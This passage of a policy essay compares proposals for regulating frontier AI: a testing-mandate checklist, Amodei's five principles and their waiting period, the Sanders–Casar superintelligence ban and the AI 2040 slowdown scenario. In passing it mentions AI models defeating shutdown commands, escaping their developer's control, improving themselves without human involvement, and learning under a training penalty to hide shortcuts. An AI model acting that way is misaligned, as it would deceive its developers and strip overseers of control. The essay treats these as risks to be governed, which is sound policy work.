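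3. **Nobody may call a pass "safe".** The official wording would be that testers found no evidence of a named danger under stated conditions, and a pass would give the company no protection in court. The carbon tax research suggests that such candour would cost the law little public support. The cost is that companies gain less from complying, so they have more reason to fight the bill.

4. **A failed or inconclusive test stops work.** The stop should cover further training and internal use as well as release. There will be false alarms, and companies will press for easy tests that seldom give unclear results, so the regulator has to choose the tests. It also needs penalties large enough to matter. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed civil penalties in June that were tied to global annual revenue and rose with repeated violations.

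5. **Evaluators don't depend on the companies for money.** Companies could pay a levy into a central fund, and the regulator could assign the testers, as in the Gujarat experiment. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, warns against copying credit rating agencies, which took money from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad ones. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation with its own standards. The cost is less choice of tester for companies and probably slower testing, because the regulator has to find qualified people and companies can outbid it for them.

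6. **Stronger law survives.** States, and later Congresses, can go further. This limits how much damage a weak mandate can do, but it makes companies follow several sets of rules and may lose the votes of members who want a single national standard.

7. **The mandate expires unless Congress renews it.** Anthropic (2026) conceded in its June policy framework that the discipline of evaluating frontier AI is young, which is a good reason not to make today's tests permanent. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a federal evaluation programme that would end after seven years without renewal. For AI that is a long time, and two or three years would make more sense. But experienced people may not join an agency that could soon close, and a hostile Congress could end the programme by doing nothing.

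Sponsors could limit the drawbacks of an expiry date by letting parts of the law expire separately. The list of approved tests could lapse after two years while the inspectors, their right of access and the power to stop work remained. Companies would then have a reason to help update the tests, because without an approved test they couldn't meet their burden of proof. Some legislators would object, with some justification, that this amounts to a halt by default if no new tests were approved in time.

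Few bills will contain all seven provisions. If a sponsor can win only two, they should probably be the one that lets stronger laws stand and the one that requires a stop after a bad result. The first keeps mistakes correctable. Without the second, even an excellent, fully independent test may change nothing. The wording about passes comes next because it takes so little to add.

### Amodei's five principles

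On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model started training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed outside testers would test the models, with power to block both release and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies.
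- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The outline at least partly meets three items in the checklist. It would allow training to be blocked after a bad test result, which no current American law does. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed. He says that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability, so passing a test would help it less in court.

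The burden of proof is less clear. Under the threshold principle, the developer would need better safeguards before going further, which puts at least part of the burden on the developer. But Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the testing principle as letting the government block a model for unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. If officials must prove the risk is unacceptable, an inconclusive result will usually let the work continue. A bill would need to specify which principle takes precedence when they conflict.

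A bill would also need a way to decide whether safety gains match a gain in capability. Testers can measure how much better a model has become at hacking, but they have no comparable measure of how much less likely it is to misbehave. Without one, a company could list its new safeguards and claim a match. None of the five principles sets an expiry date, either.

Zvi supports much of the outline but doubts it would have enough force. He asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and he thinks an uncooperative company could easily game them. He also says companies are not giving embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf (2026) made a related criticism of Amodei's September essay in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government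 penalties back them up. The November outline partly addresses this by adding a power to block.

Other critics distrust the people who would run the system. Hot Air, a conservative site, argues that evaluators and safety groups have so many financial and personal ties to Anthropic that the company would in effect be regulating its rivals. The article overstates how far Anthropic controls these groups, but the ties are a good reason to require independent funding. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. Rights of appeal and published reasons would help. The public and OpenAI's customers had neither when officials delayed GPT-5.6.

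A law along these lines would probably have a larger *d* than SB 53, because it could stop a training run. It might also have a larger *a*. A regulator that had examined and allowed a model would reassure people more than a document on a company's website does, which is why Westover and Sheffield warned of a "stamp of approval". Under the rule, a stronger mandate is a safer choice only if its extra force does more good than the extra reassurance does harm.

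### What the waiting period would buy

Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version that lasts 14 days and exempts safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

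Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how little delay the voluntary version would add. He supposes that six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off would produce a system that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He regards even this as generous, because six generations may be far too many, and because the calculation assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that the company builds up no improvements to apply as soon as each wait ends.

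On the same assumptions, the legal version would gain between 360 and 540 days. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His proposed law would therefore gain roughly the minimum he thinks useful, while Anthropic's experiment would gain less than a quarter of that minimum. By the same arithmetic, the company's decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks gains at least half as much time as all six voluntary waits.

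The real gain from the legal version could be smaller, because people and older models would continue research during the wait, and the company could prepare the next training run to begin on the last day. But a fixed wait slows progress proportionally more as AI speeds up research. A 90-day wait would make a 180-day generation one and a half times as long, but it would make the generation four times as long if AI had cut it to 30 days.

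The wording matters as much as the number of days. The wait would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might make many small improvements that never trigger it. A legislator could prevent some of this by measuring improvement since the last model that completed a wait, so that small steps add up. Lorica asks whether a restriction on self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results.

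Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Yoon of CivAI considers even the legal wait too short. Both objections are reasons to want more than Amodei proposes, but they don't show that a law with a 90-day wait would be worse than no law.

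### Amodei's reasons against a halt

Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a halt that only the United States observes, but a much weaker one to a halt that China also observes and both countries can verify. Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, the disagreement is mostly about diplomacy; otherwise, the other two reasons alone have to justify continuing.

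The decision rule leaves out AI's benefits, which are a legitimate consideration. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and a long halt would mean more deaths like that. But someone who sees a serious chance of human extinction could still accept the delay, since most of the benefits would be available later.

The insufficiency premise disputes the belief that companies can build AI safely, and both AISI's directors and Anthropic's own interpretability team have given reasons to doubt that belief. Amodei could still be right, because researchers may find better methods in time. But his promise to stop doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on Anthropic recognising its own error, and several companies have already weakened similar promises.

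Amodei claims that a halt is infeasible, but its feasibility also depends partly on his own influence. If the heads of the leading companies asked Congress for a verified international halt, *h* would rise. A campaigner can therefore welcome his support for a mandate and still count his opposition to a halt as one of the obstacles to it.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator, a cabinet-level department, would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as defeating shutdown commands. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

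The bill resembles a mandate more than its name suggests. The pause would end once the regulator was operating, which might happen long before anyone could show that a much stronger model was safe. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Officials would have to judge models case by case, and Westover and Sheffield's objection would apply to those judgments too. The permanent ban would still limit what companies could build.

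To enforce the ban, officials would also need tests to decide whether a system counts as superintelligent. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, but the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Today's best models already match people on a broad range of tasks, so the broader wording might ban some products now on sale. Under the narrower wording, companies could argue for years about what "most domains" means.

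Another part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. No one can test that ability directly, and a failed attempt in a simulation would prove little. The law could avoid this problem by presuming that a system has the ability until the developer shows otherwise, but this would also stop some systems that don't have it.

The bill's strongest point on the checklist is that work stops first. It would also build a great deal of capacity if the department could hire enough experts. The main difficulty is passing it. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress to which it was introduced, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). They could reintroduce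 the bill, but President Trump could veto it, and not every Democrat supports a ban.

A legislator could co-sponsor both this bill and a mandate, but colleagues who would otherwise have accepted the ban might then settle for testing. Someone who wants both might therefore write into the mandate that a specified result, such as a frontier model escaping its developer's control, triggers the Sanders–Casar pause. That would be weaker than stopping now but stronger than leaving the next step to a future debate.

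### The plan to delay superintelligence to 2040

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote mainly to recommend policy, describes how an international agreement might work. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Companies in several countries then develop AI slowly, with their research open to outside inspection, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), it would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

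The transparency would go far beyond anything in current law. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. They could then examine how a company trained a model as well as how the finished model behaved in tests. For instance, they could look for a training penalty that taught the model to hide shortcuts, like the one Google reported. Publishing the research would also help weaker developers catch up, which is part of the plan's aim of preventing a single company or country from controlling superintelligence, but it would help anyone who broke the agreement too.

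The delay would not stop economic change. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that in the scenario the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. This partly answers Amodei's concern about lost benefits, though voters might not find it reassuring.

A testing mandate would do little to prepare for such an agreement. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Buteau identifies tracking chips and large data centres as the plan's first mechanism. Other measures that Amodei supports may therefore be more useful for such an agreement than his five principles. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants Congress to add three bills on chips and exports to its annual defence bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require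 a way to verify where exported advanced chips are. Amodei supports these bills to keep the American lead over China, but inspectors enforcing a joint slowdown would need the same information.

The scenario also gives a date for judging *c*. If an agreement came in 2029, inspectors hired under a law passed in 2027 would have about two years to prepare. An American chip registry might be ready by then, but a monitoring system that both governments trusted probably would not be unless they started building it well before the agreement. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Axios that the plan's audience probably would not listen. Someone who agrees with him would enter a low *h*, which makes a mandate easier to justify.

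| Proposal | When work stops | What lets it resume | What it would build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | After a finding of unacceptable risk, or above a threshold without matching safeguards | Better safeguards, or the end of a waiting period | Licensed testers, embedded evaluators and a power over training |
| Sanders–Casar bill | At once for advanced development, and permanently for superintelligence | A working regulator with rules and model reviews | A federal department with monitoring powers |
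| *AI 2040* | When the United States and China agree | Slow progress that both countries can verify | Chip tracking, open research and international inspection |

### Signs to look for within a year

A legislator who votes for a mandate should be able to check whether her numbers were reasonable within a year of the law taking effect, using the evidence listed in the table. Most of it would come from public records or a cheap survey.

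| What to check | Points to false assurance | Points to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Company advertising and investor filings | The company cites passed tests as evidence that its models are safe | The company warns investors that a regulator could stop a training run |
| Debates on stronger bills | Members who backed the mandate cite it as a reason to wait | Members use its test results to argue for more |
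| A randomised survey | People who first read about the law support a halt less than people who don't | Not applicable |
| The regulator's staff | Posts stay empty, or companies lend the experts | Staff can test a frontier model without the developer's help |
| A practice stop | The regulator has never tried one | A company stopped a large job on the regulator's order and inspectors confirmed it |
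| Declared training runs | The regulator files the declarations | Inspectors compare them with chip and power records and investigate differences |

Investor filings are worth watching because Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026 and must now describe its main business risks in public. Share prices are less informative. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published his outline. Investors may have thought regulation would make the company safer or hurt its rivals, or they may have been reacting to something else, and we can't tell which from one morning's trading.

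The practice stop may be the best test of the regulator's capacity. OpenAI's Control Room can already cut off research jobs centrally, so a practice stop need not be expensive. It would show whether the regulator knew which jobs were running, whom to call and how to check that the company had obeyed. If the regulator couldn't do this for one company with a year's notice, it probably couldn't halt the whole industry in an emergency.

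Some effects will take longer to appear. Congress may not consider a stronger bill in the first year, and a new agency usually hires slowly, so the legislator should write down beforehand what would change her mind. The unsure reader in the first table gave the capacity a 40% chance of being ready in time. If half the inspectors' posts were still empty after a year and nobody had held a practice stop, she might cut that to 20%. Her net loss would then be three points, above the limit of 2.5, and she should vote to renew the mandate only if her colleagues agreed to fix it.
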